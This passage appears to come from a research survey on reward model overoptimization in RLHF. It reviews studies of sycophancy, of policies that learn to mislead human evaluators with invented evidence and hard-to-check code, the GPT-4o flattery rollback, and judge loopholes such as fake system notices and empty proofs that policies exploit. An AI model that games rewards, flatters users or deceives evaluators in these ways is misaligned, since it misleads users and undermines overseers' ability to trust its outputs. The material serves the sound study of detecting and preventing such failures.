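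Confidence is easier to isolate. Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". People who know an answer tend to state it plainly, so directness is reasonable evidence of correctness. But all five reward models preferred a direct wrong answer to the same wrong answer with a hedge. When the right answer was hedged instead, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. In the Ramaphosa comparison, by contrast, the person preferred an answer with a caveat.

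They also appended a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and recorded which level earned the most reward. A good reward model would favor high confidence only when the answer was right. The correlation between favored confidence and correctness ranged from 0.001 for DeBERTa to 0.35 for the best of the five models. Optimizing a policy against such scores creates a strong incentive to drop hedges, with little incentive to keep them where the policy is likely to be wrong.

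### Agreement with the user

A good answer agrees with a user who is right, so Fein and colleagues tested what happens when the user is wrong. They kept only questions that a reward model answered correctly without any suggestion, then added a suggestion to the user's message.

| Reward model | Agreed when the user was wrong | Agreed when the user was right |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
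| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

Ideally, a model would agree with wrong users 0% of the time and with right users 100% of the time. The AllenAI model comes close to the ideal when the user is right, and it would rank best of the five in a test that included only such users. DeBERTa agrees with right and wrong users about equally often, so a user's suggestion removes its earlier ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

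*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) takes prompts in which a user states something false, samples 64 answers to each that agree and 64 that correct the mistake, and scores them all with public reward models. On a substantial share of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. An average across all prompts can hide this. Because best-of-n selects answers separately for each prompt, it can make agreement more common on these prompts even if the same reward model favors corrections on all the others.

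These biases also overlap. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes work by Beigi and colleagues, who found that exploits of length and of agreement occupy nearly the same region of a reward model's internal representation. A policy optimized to exploit only one also began to exploit the other. Longer answers may therefore be a side effect of growing flattery, or the reverse.

### Two gaps

A reward model may favor agreement because it generalized badly from labels in which agreement happened to coincide with quality. Or the labelers themselves may like being agreed with, in which case the model's scores won't reflect what they want even if it predicts their choices perfectly.

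The 2022 experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and the labels, which Gao and colleagues call its main limitation. They illustrate the gap between the labels and intent with a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. More comparisons and larger reward models narrow the gap between proxy and labels, as the 2022 curves show, but they can't bring the labels closer to intent, because a better reward model copies the labelers' mistakes more faithfully.

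*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues analyzed human preference data released by Anthropic and found that labelers were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. They also found that optimizing against preference models sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement.

In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a Gemma model, rather than people, labeled answers under the guidance of Claude's constitution, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to those labels still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

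### Evaluators who approved wrong answers

Measuring the second gap requires both human approval and an independent record of what was correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had both in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on two tasks and asked people to evaluate the outputs from before and after training.

In the first task, the policy read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far too long for the 35 evaluators to read in full in the three minutes they had for each question. Wen and colleagues trained one policy with a reward model based on general chatbot preferences and another with a reward model based on human judgments of this kind of argument.

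In the second task, programming, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. A program earned its reward by passing the two easiest of the benchmark's tests, rather than by scoring well with a learned model. Wen and colleagues chose these tests because evaluators in a pilot had written only two or three simple tests per program.

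| | Questions, general reward model | Questions, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three runs, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a 1.8-point drop for the general reward model. In the task-specific run, the evaluators did worse than chance. They tried no less hard, and on programs they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's outputs and wrote slightly more tests.

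The trained policy's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent than the starting policy's, and its made-up evidence, including statistics, was more plausible. Its wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote. In one example, the trained policy's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the starting policy's passed 58.3%, but only the trained policy's program passed all of the evaluator's own tests. As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained policies on correctness itself, which improved correctness and made the policies' wrong outputs mislead people far less often.

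Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later tried to reproduce the work, and their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on the question-answering results. They found that the training code had cut each story to a few hundred tokens. In about 87% of cases, according to GPT-4o, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The policy couldn't learn to answer correctly, and because the reward model wasn't given any of the story, it could score an argument only on whether it sounded good.

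Chandna and colleagues repeated the run with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both models, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but had stayed near 50% in the original run.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but their control run doesn't support this. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance instead of falling as the proxy reward rose. So the newer model or the added reasoning must have made some difference too. Flat accuracy would also be compatible with Wen and colleagues' claim that approval rose more than correctness. Only a new study with human evaluators could settle that, and Chandna and colleagues didn't run one.

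*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They say that truncation is common in RL software, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model because real evaluators can't check long documents either. That is true of much real labeling. But the 2024 paper presented its set-up as standard practice and didn't mention the truncation, and few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it can't answer.

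The results still show that when neither the policy nor the reward has access to the truth, optimization can produce persuasion instead, and that it misleads people. But they are poor evidence of how often this happens in ordinary RLHF. The programming result has held up better. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the programming prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The critics don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

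### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

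Test results before launch were good, and the warnings from expert testers were vague. Some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style than about flattery, and no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, although OpenAI staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI launched the update because trial users had responded well to it, and later called the launch the wrong decision.

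OpenAI first changed the model's system prompt late on the Sunday after launch, then began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and to let behavioral problems block a launch even when user trials look good. It planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but didn't promise to stop training on user feedback.

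Lambert presents the case in his lecture on overoptimization, but OpenAI had also changed the reward. A small invented example shows how the two interact. Suppose 10% of a starting policy's answers are flattering and the rest are frank. The primary signal scores flattery one point below frankness, user ratings score it three points above, and the reward is a weighted average of the two. The formula for the optimal policy that Gans derives then gives these shares of flattering answers:

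| Weight on user ratings | Weak optimization (λ = 1) | Strong optimization (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 1.5% |
| 30% | 12% | 45% |

When user ratings have a weight of 20%, the primary signal has the larger effect, and stronger optimization makes flattery rarer. At 30%, user ratings have the larger effect, and stronger optimization makes flattery more common. Under weak optimization, raising the weight from 20% to 30% increases flattery by only about four percentage points, which testers could easily miss.

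The GPT-4o case is probably best described as a change in the reward, with optimization amplifying its effect. Calling it overoptimization in the sense of the 2022 experiment would require evidence that quality rose and then fell as pressure increased against a fixed reward, and OpenAI hasn't published such a curve. The trial users' approval also suggests that much of the failure lay in the second gap, since the update gave people something they liked in the moment that turned out to be the wrong thing to optimize.

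### Rare at the start, or new

Most of these errors involve behavior that was common in the starting policy. Any language model produces answers of different lengths, with and without hedges, and sometimes agrees with a mistaken user. Before PPO, evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study already accepted 41–47% of the wrong answers to questions and 30% of the wrong programs. Training raised each share by at least half. The starting policy also invented evidence, though some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant.

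Chandna and colleagues found the clearest precedent by accident. Each of their reproduced policies gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Wen and colleagues hadn't known that the starting policy they released already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

Such errors stay hidden because they do little harm at first, whereas answer C in Gans's example stayed hidden because it was rare. A bias toward length or confidence does little harm while those features correlate with quality, and the bias in GPT-4o's user ratings did little harm while another signal outweighed it. Developers can find such biases by testing ordinary outputs, as Fein and colleagues did, but it is harder to predict how much optimization will amplify them.

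Wrong programs that pass all of an evaluator's tests are closer to a rare error. The starting policy's wrong programs typically failed the first test, though Wen and colleagues don't report how often one passed every test.

None of these studies identifies an error that the starting policy could not have produced, and sampling could hardly prove that such an error exists. If an exploit appears in none of 1,000 samples, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 (at 95% confidence). At that rate, best-of-1,000 sampling would draw at least one instance about 95% of the time. Reinforcement learning can move further from the starting policy, because each new batch comes from a policy that training has already shifted. Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy until it wrote only a content-free opening sentence. It may have got there through outputs that were each only slightly unusual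 for the policy at the time.

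## Forecasting how much true reward is lost

A developer who has optimized only lightly against a reward model sees true reward rising. To decide how much further to optimize, the developer needs to know where true reward will peak and how fast it will then fall. Gao and colleagues tested whether their laws could predict this from measurements taken under lighter optimization.

### From 1,000 samples to 60,000

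Gao et al. chose the best-of-n law, d(α − βd), when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then sampled up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and compared the new gold scores with curves fitted to the earlier range. They call this "a true advance prediction" and judged the predictions accurate, but they show the match only in plots and do not quantify the error.

The law depends on d, the square root of the KL divergence, so extrapolating from 1,000 samples to 60,000 increases d by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16. Gold reward can still change a lot over that range. For the invented proxy with α = 1 and β = 0.25, it falls from 0.95 to 0.66.

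Gao and colleagues tested the reinforcement-learning law similarly, by fitting α and β to the low-KL data and extending the curves to higher KL. This is weaker evidence, because they had already seen all the reinforcement-learning data when they chose the formula. The test shows how well early data determine the coefficients, but not whether anyone could have chosen the formula in advance.

Proxy reward was harder to predict, and extrapolations of it were too low at high KL. Someone who extrapolated both scores would therefore underestimate the gap between them, even if their forecast of gold reward were perfect. A developer who saw proxy reward exceed its forecast could mistake that for good news.

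### Why early measurements leave the peak uncertain

This forecast requires gold scores at the optimization pressures already tried, because α and β describe the gold curve, and proxy reward keeps rising after gold reward peaks. The reward model and the optimizer also have to stay the same, since retraining the reward model can change both coefficients, and coefficients fitted to best-of-n don't carry over to PPO.

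Even with all this, the rising part of the curve may be of little help in predicting the peak. The table gives the gold reward under the best-of-n law for three invented pairs of coefficients.

| n | α = 1.1, β = 0.33 | α = 1.0, β = 0.25 | α = 0.9, β = 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 1.18 |
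| 60,000 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 1.15 |
| n at the peak | about 43 | about 147 | about 3,000 |

Up to n = 16, the outer two curves stay within 0.03 of the middle one. If gold scores have a standard deviation of 1, an average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 0.03, so a developer with that many scored prompts could hardly tell the three curves apart. Yet by n = 60,000, the first proxy has lost 80% of its peak gain, while the third has lost 4%.

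This happens because β multiplies d², which is small near the start, so a slightly larger α can offset a larger β. If the number of measurements, their noise and their relative spacing in d stay the same, the uncertainty in β is inversely proportional to the largest KL measured. Going from n = 16 to n = 1,000 raises that KL from 1.8 to 5.9 nats and cuts the uncertainty by more than two thirds. But for the first two proxies, this more precise forecast comes only after true reward has begun to decline.

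The reinforcement-learning peak looks even harder to locate, because its position depends exponentially on α/β. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.25, gold reward peaks at 16 nats. If the estimate of β is 10% too high, the predicted peak is at 11 nats, and if it is 10% too low, at 28. But the true curve is so flat near its top that stopping at 11 nats loses only 2% of the peak gain, and stopping at 28 loses 4%. A rough estimate of β is therefore good enough for deciding when to stop, though a fit to early data may not be accurate enough even for that.

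Taking a KL budget from someone else's experiment is riskier. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained with GRPO whose accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01 nats, whereas OpenAI's researchers could typically reach about 10 nats in tasks such as summarization before the true objective began to fall. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger test had dropped by 43 percentage points.

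The logged KL looks too small to explain the whole fall in accuracy, though. By Pinsker's inequality, two distributions with a KL divergence of K nats can differ by at most √(K/2) in the probability of any event. If the logged values applied to whole answers on the test questions, accuracy at steps 15 and 45 could differ by at most about 8 points, half the recorded fall. With so few questions, chance may explain some of the rest. The log may also show an average per token, as training software often does, and the total for an answer of several hundred tokens could then be a few nats. Anyone who transfers a KL budget has to check whether it is measured per token or per answer.

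### Other reward models and larger datasets

Because α and β change smoothly with proxy size under best-of-n, a developer could estimate both for an untrained size and use them to predict the peak gold reward. Gao and colleagues report predicting peaks this way, but they don't describe holding out a size and forecasting it from the others, as they did for high values of n. Their result shows that the trend is regular, but it is weaker evidence that the trend can be extrapolated to new sizes.

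Extrapolating to larger datasets is also difficult because √(log M) and log M fit some of the results of Aouad and colleagues almost equally well. If a developer extended both fits from the measured range of 600 to 300,000 comparisons to 30 million, the extra data would add 59% of the gain already seen across that range under the square-root law and 74% under the logarithmic law (by arithmetic). The disagreement is mild, since improvement is slow and steady under both laws. It would harm only someone deciding whether the last increment was worth the cost of the labels.

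### Sudden drops under hand-written rewards

All these forecasts assume the curve continues smoothly. Earlier in 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt had found exceptions in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed reward functions for four simulated environments and trained policies on each, with parameter counts spanning two to four orders of magnitude.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell as policies grew | Abruptly |
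|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic policy | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
| Epidemic policy | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid, a video game | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
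| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Counts health risk but not the cost of treatment | Yes | No |

The clearest example of an abrupt change is the on-ramp failure, which Laidlaw and colleagues also use as an illustration. The proxy is average speed. Smaller policies merged their cars and slowed the highway traffic slightly. Only the larger policies stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. Because the cars on the highway far outnumbered those on the ramp, this raised the average speed even though the average commute got longer.

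Pan and colleagues call such a change a phase transition, a threshold of capability at which the policy's behavior changes qualitatively and true reward drops sharply. This could happen because training favors the strategy that earns the most proxy reward among those the policy can carry out. If a small policy earns slightly more proxy reward by merging and a larger one earns slightly more by stopping the cars, proxy reward hardly changes at the size where the strategy switches. True reward, however, drops by the full difference between the two strategies. The smaller policies only merge, so no curve fitted to their results could predict the drop.

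The proxy's correlation with true reward would have given little warning either. Pan and colleagues measured it early in training and again at the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower at the later checkpoint but still clearly positive in most cases, including some where true reward had fallen. The exception was the on-ramp case, where it was negative. Laidlaw and colleagues later found a positive correlation between speed and short commutes under their own base policy, so the sign depends on which policy generates the driving data.

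Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies directly, by comparing each policy's choices with those of a small trusted policy. Each of their detectors scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing gives 50%.

These results are only limited evidence about reward models. People wrote the nine rewards as formulas, so none of the errors came from a network that had generalized badly from comparisons. The policies were not language models. Pan and colleagues also varied the size of the policy, whereas the 2022 laws describe one policy under increasing optimization pressure. Policy size and optimization pressure can have different effects even within one environment. The table lists the game proxy with too little weight on smooth movement as harmless because true reward didn't fall as policy size increased, but training a policy on that proxy for longer first raised true reward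 and then lowered it.

With learned rewards, the changes are mostly smoother, as in the gradual trends in proxy size and data described earlier. The 2022 comparison of policy sizes also found no abrupt change, but it covered only two sizes, one five times the size of the other.

Best-of-n should produce smooth curves because, mathematically, doubling the number of samples can at most double the share of outputs that contain an exploit, whereas reinforcement learning has no such limit.

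Averaging also smooths the curves, because the selected answer jumps at different values of n on different prompts. An exploit that works on every prompt would not average out this way. Tiwari and colleagues' policy learned such an exploit, an empty opening sentence, within 100 training steps, so large, fast changes in behavior can happen with learned rewards too. This change might not look abrupt on a plot against KL, though, since a policy can move far from its starting point in 100 steps.

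### Whether accuracy tests predict the damage

Few developers can afford to measure a gold curve for each reward model. They usually check its accuracy instead, the share of comparisons on which it prefers the better answer. If the proxy's only error were independent, normally distributed noise, this would be enough. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, derive the relation between accuracy and k, the fraction of an apparent gain that is real, and solve it numerically. It also has a simple closed form:

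k = cos²(π · (1 − accuracy)).

About 90% of the apparent gain is real at 90% accuracy, half at 75%, and a tenth at 60%.

To test how well a proxy's accuracy predicts the gain in true reward, Wen, Lou and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. They optimized a policy against each proxy and divided its gain in gold reward by the gain from optimizing the gold model itself. Accuracy explained a little over half of the variation in this ratio under best-of-n (a correlation of 0.75) and about 40% under PPO (0.64).

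That leaves a lot unexplained, given that these reward models differed only in their labels. Gold reward also declined very differently for proxies with similar accuracy. With one gold model, it hardly fell as n grew, but with another it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy. Independent noise can't cause a fall, so Wen, Lou and colleagues suspect other Goodhart effects.

The choice of comparisons in the test also matters. The most informative comparisons for best-of-n were between middling and poor answers, while for PPO they were between the best answers and middling ones. This fits the theory, since stronger optimization makes the proxy's ranking near the top more important. More surprisingly, testing on the policy's own answers didn't consistently improve the prediction. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* warns that benchmark accuracy may mislead when a policy's outputs differ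 substantially from the benchmark's. That warning is sound in principle, but in these experiments the quality of the answers mattered more than which model wrote them.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied 14 publicly available reward models on mathematics problems, where an answer key gives the true reward. They fitted the 2022 best-of-n law to the true and proxy rewards for n up to 1,024, and defined the degree of overoptimization, γ, as the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true-reward curve. Measuring γ for a single reward model takes more than 500,000 generated solutions, so they looked for a test that needed less computation to predict γ. The table shows how much of the variation in γ several tests explained (r²) for two policies.

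| Solutions compared in the test | Mathematics policy | General policy |
|---|---|---|
| One written by a person, one wrong solution from an unaligned GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One correct, one wrong from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One correct, three versions of the same wrong solution in different styles | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| One correct, nine wrong from various models | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Three correct, three wrong, all from various models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

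The first row shows the mathematics test from RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, which predicts almost none of the loss in true reward. Its correct solutions were written by humans and average 219 tokens, while typical machine-written solutions average 407, so a reward model can score well or badly because of length. Kim and colleagues got much better predictions by having GPT-4o rewrite the human solutions step by step and by drawing wrong solutions from many models.

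The high figures at the bottom of the table are less impressive than they look. In the test with nine wrong solutions, a reward model passes if it ranks the one correct solution first out of ten, which is close to testing whether best-of-10 would succeed. It is therefore not very surprising that the results predict how best-of-n behaves when the KL divergence is a few nats higher.

γ is also a flawed measure of damage because it counts any gap between proxy and true reward, even if true reward never falls. If true reward were always half of proxy reward, γ would equal 1, but more optimization would still increase true reward. So up to about 6 nats, these tests predict how far true reward will fall short of the proxy, but they don't separately predict whether true reward will decline.

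Kim and colleagues warn against designing benchmarks to match γ as closely as possible. The test that best predicted PPO results explained over 83% of their variation, while a test that tracked γ more closely, at about 0.9, explained only 74%. They see this as another case of Goodhart's law. For code and safety, they compared benchmark scores only with best-of-16 results. Their design ranked reward models better than existing benchmarks did, but the linear relation for safety was not significant.

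*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that a reward model's accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly, can't bound the loss of true reward uniformly across all problems, even when combined with a measure of how far the policy has moved. It also points out that stretching or squeezing the scores without changing their order leaves accuracy unchanged. Best-of-n is unaffected too, because it uses only the ranking. But reinforcement learning with a KL penalty weights each output exponentially by its score, so two reward models with identical rankings can produce different policies. This may partly explain why accuracy predicted PPO results less well.

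Newer proposals focus on the highest-ranked outputs. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compares the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, because averages miss disagreements among the highest-scoring outputs, and those outputs affect optimization most. *Whether or Where?* (2026) examines how well the proxy's ranking matches true quality within a fixed pool of candidates. Both methods need trusted scores for outputs near the top, and the outputs that matter under much stronger optimization may not appear in any pool of practical size. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) observes that progress in evaluating reward models has not brought a matching improvement in how well the models work in use.

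### Policies that work against the reward model

Gao and colleagues warn that their laws may fail once policies can deliberately manipulate the reward model, and suggest this could come with phase changes.

Manipulation would undermine the data behind a forecast as well as the formula. Fitting α and β to early measurements assumes that the policy behaves the same way whether or not the gold model will score its output. A policy that could tell which outputs would be scored might do well only on those. The fitted law could then match the scored outputs closely but be wrong about the rest.

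## Forecasting which error appears, and when

A curve of gold reward against optimization pressure shows the total loss from all of a proxy's errors. Two reward models could lead to the same loss of gold reward at each KL divergence, and therefore the same fitted α and β, even if one loss comes from a policy that pads its answers and the other from a policy that flatters users. To correct the error or watch for it during training, a developer needs to know which one it will be.

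Several papers from 2026 try to predict either which error a policy will exploit or the training step at which it starts. Some took the score from a language model acting as the judge, and the rest got it by running the policy's programs against tests. None used a reward model trained on human comparisons.

### Exposure

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) describes experiments in which a language-model judge compared a policy's answer to a math problem with the reference answer, and the judge's verdict was the only reward. Researchers already knew that such judges sometimes accept outputs with no mathematics in them, such as a stray symbol or a bare claim that the answer is correct, but they didn't know which of these outputs a policy would learn to produce.

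Reinforcement learning can reinforce an output only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply two rates that a developer can measure before training. The propensity p is the share of the starting policy's responses that consist of a given pattern. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of problems on which the judge accepts that pattern as a correct answer. Their product is the pattern's exposure. The policy in these experiments wrote 256 responses per training step, so

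expected rewarded responses per step = 256 · p · FPR.

The table shows two starting policies, each with two patterns, facing the same judge.

| Starting policy | Pattern | Propensity | FPR | Rewarded responses per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | False authority (a claim that an advanced method confirmed the answer) | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 |
| One | Empty proof (a claim that the answer is provable, with no working) | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 |
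| Two | Empty proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 |
| Two | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 |

The first row is 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3. Policy one rarely wrote the empty proof, so that error would earn fewer than half as many rewards as false authority, even though the judge accepted it more often. Policy two wrote the fake system notice more often than the empty proof, but the judge rejected most of those notices. In training, policy one first exploited false authority and policy two first exploited the empty proof, both at step 60.

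An audit of the judge alone measures only one of the two factors in this product. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined the program tests for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, and found that for 28.5% of the tasks, the tests accepted a wrong patch. That rate is worrying, but it doesn't measure how often a policy would write such a patch.

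### Planting the patterns

Lyu and colleagues couldn't test exposure on an ordinary policy because it hardly ever wrote the patterns. Their base policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced at least one of the 14 listed patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Even a judge that accepted every pattern would have rewarded, on average, fewer than 0.03 of these responses per step.

They raised the rates by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of these with the patterns. They split the 14 patterns into three groups and gave each group a different dose, with each pattern making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated the doses across three starting policies, so each pattern appeared once at every dose while the judge's FPR for it stayed fixed. If the FPR alone determined which pattern a policy exploits first, rotating the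 doses would not change which pattern came first.

The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each. Of these, 24 covered every combination of four judges, the three starting policies and two problem sets, one hard and one easy. Another nine tested three further judges on the hard problems, and three were controls without planted patterns. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted outputs showing it had risen by at least five percentage points at two evaluations in a row.

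Exploitation occurred in 12 runs. The pattern with the highest exposure (FPR times propensity) was exploited first in all 12, the pattern with the highest FPR in only 6, and the one with the highest propensity in 2. In 5 runs, the first pattern exploited had neither the highest FPR nor the highest propensity.

The judge's FPR was still a good guide to which patterns were at risk. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, an exploited pattern had a higher FPR than an unexploited one 93.7% of the time and a higher exposure 97.4% of the time. Exposure is most useful when the judge accepts several patterns and we want to predict which one will be exploited.

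Twelve out of 12 also overstates the evidence a little, because the 12 runs share three starting policies. Lyu and colleagues added six runs with only two planted patterns each. Each run had its own starting policy, and two of those policies are the ones in the table. Exposure predicted the correct pattern in all six runs, while in each run either FPR alone or propensity alone would have predicted the wrong one. But they trained only starting policies whose leading pattern had at least 1.3 times the exposure of the other, so these runs don't test closer cases.

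The evidence that propensity causes exploitation is more mixed. The number of exploited patterns rose with the dose, from none of 112 at 0.3% to two at 1.2% and seven at 4.0%, but the trend was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056). Policies in these runs exploited only four different patterns, so the test had little power.

The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers, which almost never contain the patterns, did not help forecast exploitation. One judge graded 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly, yet policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was built from graded 93.3% correctly, and a policy exploited it in one run.

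### How soon exploitation starts

Across the 12 runs, the onset step t of the first exploit depended on its expected rewards per step, x, roughly as

t ≈ 281 · x^(−1.03).

Doubling a pattern's exposure about halves the time until the model starts exploiting it. Lyu and colleagues suggest that exploitation starts after a roughly fixed number of rewarded responses, so the pattern that collects them fastest is exploited first. That number is only loosely fixed, since it ranged from 234 to 804 across patterns.

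For policy one in the table, the formula predicts onset at step 82, with a 90% range of 44 to 153. The onsets in all six added runs fell within their predicted ranges, but they all came early, at 62–73% of the predicted step, because the leading patterns sped up more than they had in the main runs. The formula gives the right order of magnitude, but it predicted onset too late as soon as the planting changed.

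No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 expected rewards per step took off in the main runs. Lyu and colleagues set this threshold using the four main judges, and it correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of the nine runs with the other three judges. The threshold probably depends on the length of the run, though. Under the formula above, a pattern with an exposure of 0.5 would need about 570 steps to take off, nearly twice the length of these runs. Some patterns that looked harmless might therefore have taken off in longer runs.

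### Blocking one pattern

After patching a known flaw, a developer would like to know what the policy will exploit instead. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that always rejected one pattern, and recorded their predictions before training. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs, while FPR alone predicted it in none.

Two of those three successes are weaker than they look. In these runs, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest FPR, but the policy had not exploited that pattern first even when it was available, and it exploited the same pattern first as before. In the other two runs, the rule blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited first, and exposure correctly predicted the replacement in one of them. In the run it got wrong, exposure predicted the fake system notice, which the judge accepted 30% of the time.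 The judge already accepted 26% of the policy's outputs overall, so the notice was barely more likely to be accepted than a typical answer.

Blocking the winner also bought little time, since the replacement emerged only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other.

### Why the exploits appeared on hard problems

The failed prediction points to something that exposure leaves out. GRPO, the training algorithm in these runs, compares each response with the others that the policy wrote for the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, and the result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces the response. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, each accepted response has an advantage of

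√(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

When a judge scores eight responses to the same problem as 1 (accepted) or 0 (rejected), the advantage of an accepted response is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. This advantage is 1.62 if the judge accepts two of the eight and 0.72 if it accepts five. Honest attempts mostly fail on a hard problem, so an accepted exploit is one of few rewarded responses and training reinforces it strongly.

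The runs fit this account. The base policy solved the hard problems once or twice in eight attempts and the easy ones five to seven times. In seven of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problems, exploitation occurred on the hard set, and it never occurred on the easy set. On easy problems, patterns stayed flat at exposures of up to 9.4, which is almost five times the threshold for hard ones. The two sets also came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

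Lyu and colleagues tried a score that replaces FPR with the expected advantage, which is positive only if the judge accepts the pattern more often than it accepts the policy's average output. The new score raised ranking accuracy from 97.4% to 99.3%, but it made a wrong prediction in the same blocked run.

A latent error can appear when a developer moves from easy problems to hard ones, even if the policy, the judge and the pattern's exposure all stay the same.

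### When a second exploit takes over

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts the first exploit but not later ones. In six of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, a second pattern took off later. The clearest cases come from four of the added runs, which paired a common pattern with a rarer one that the judge accepted more often. In three of the four, the rarer pattern had replaced the common one by step 300, although its exposure before training was only 0.89 to 1.46, below the level at which any pattern took off in the main runs.

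In one of these runs, the judge accepted outputs with a stray symbol 69% of the time and those with an empty opener, a phrase that introduces reasoning with none after it, 86% of the time. At first, the judge accepted only about a fifth of all outputs, so both patterns did much better than the group average. The symbol spread first because the policy wrote it 4.6 times as often as the opener. Once outputs with the symbol made up most of each group, the average rose toward 69%, and writing the symbol was no longer better than average. The empty opener was still better than average, and it began spreading rapidly 130 steps later.

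In all six takeovers, the judge accepted the later pattern more often than the earlier one. But the policy also has to keep producing the later pattern long enough for it to become more common. In the fourth of the added runs, which used policy one from the table, the empty proof disappeared from the outputs before it could overtake false authority.

Gans's formula for the optimal policy has the same feature, because an output's starting probability matters less as the penalty weight λ shrinks. If the two acceptance rates are used as scores, the formula implies that the symbol remains more common than the opener until λ falls below about 0.11. Below that, the opener is more common because the judge's preference for it outweighs its lower starting probability.

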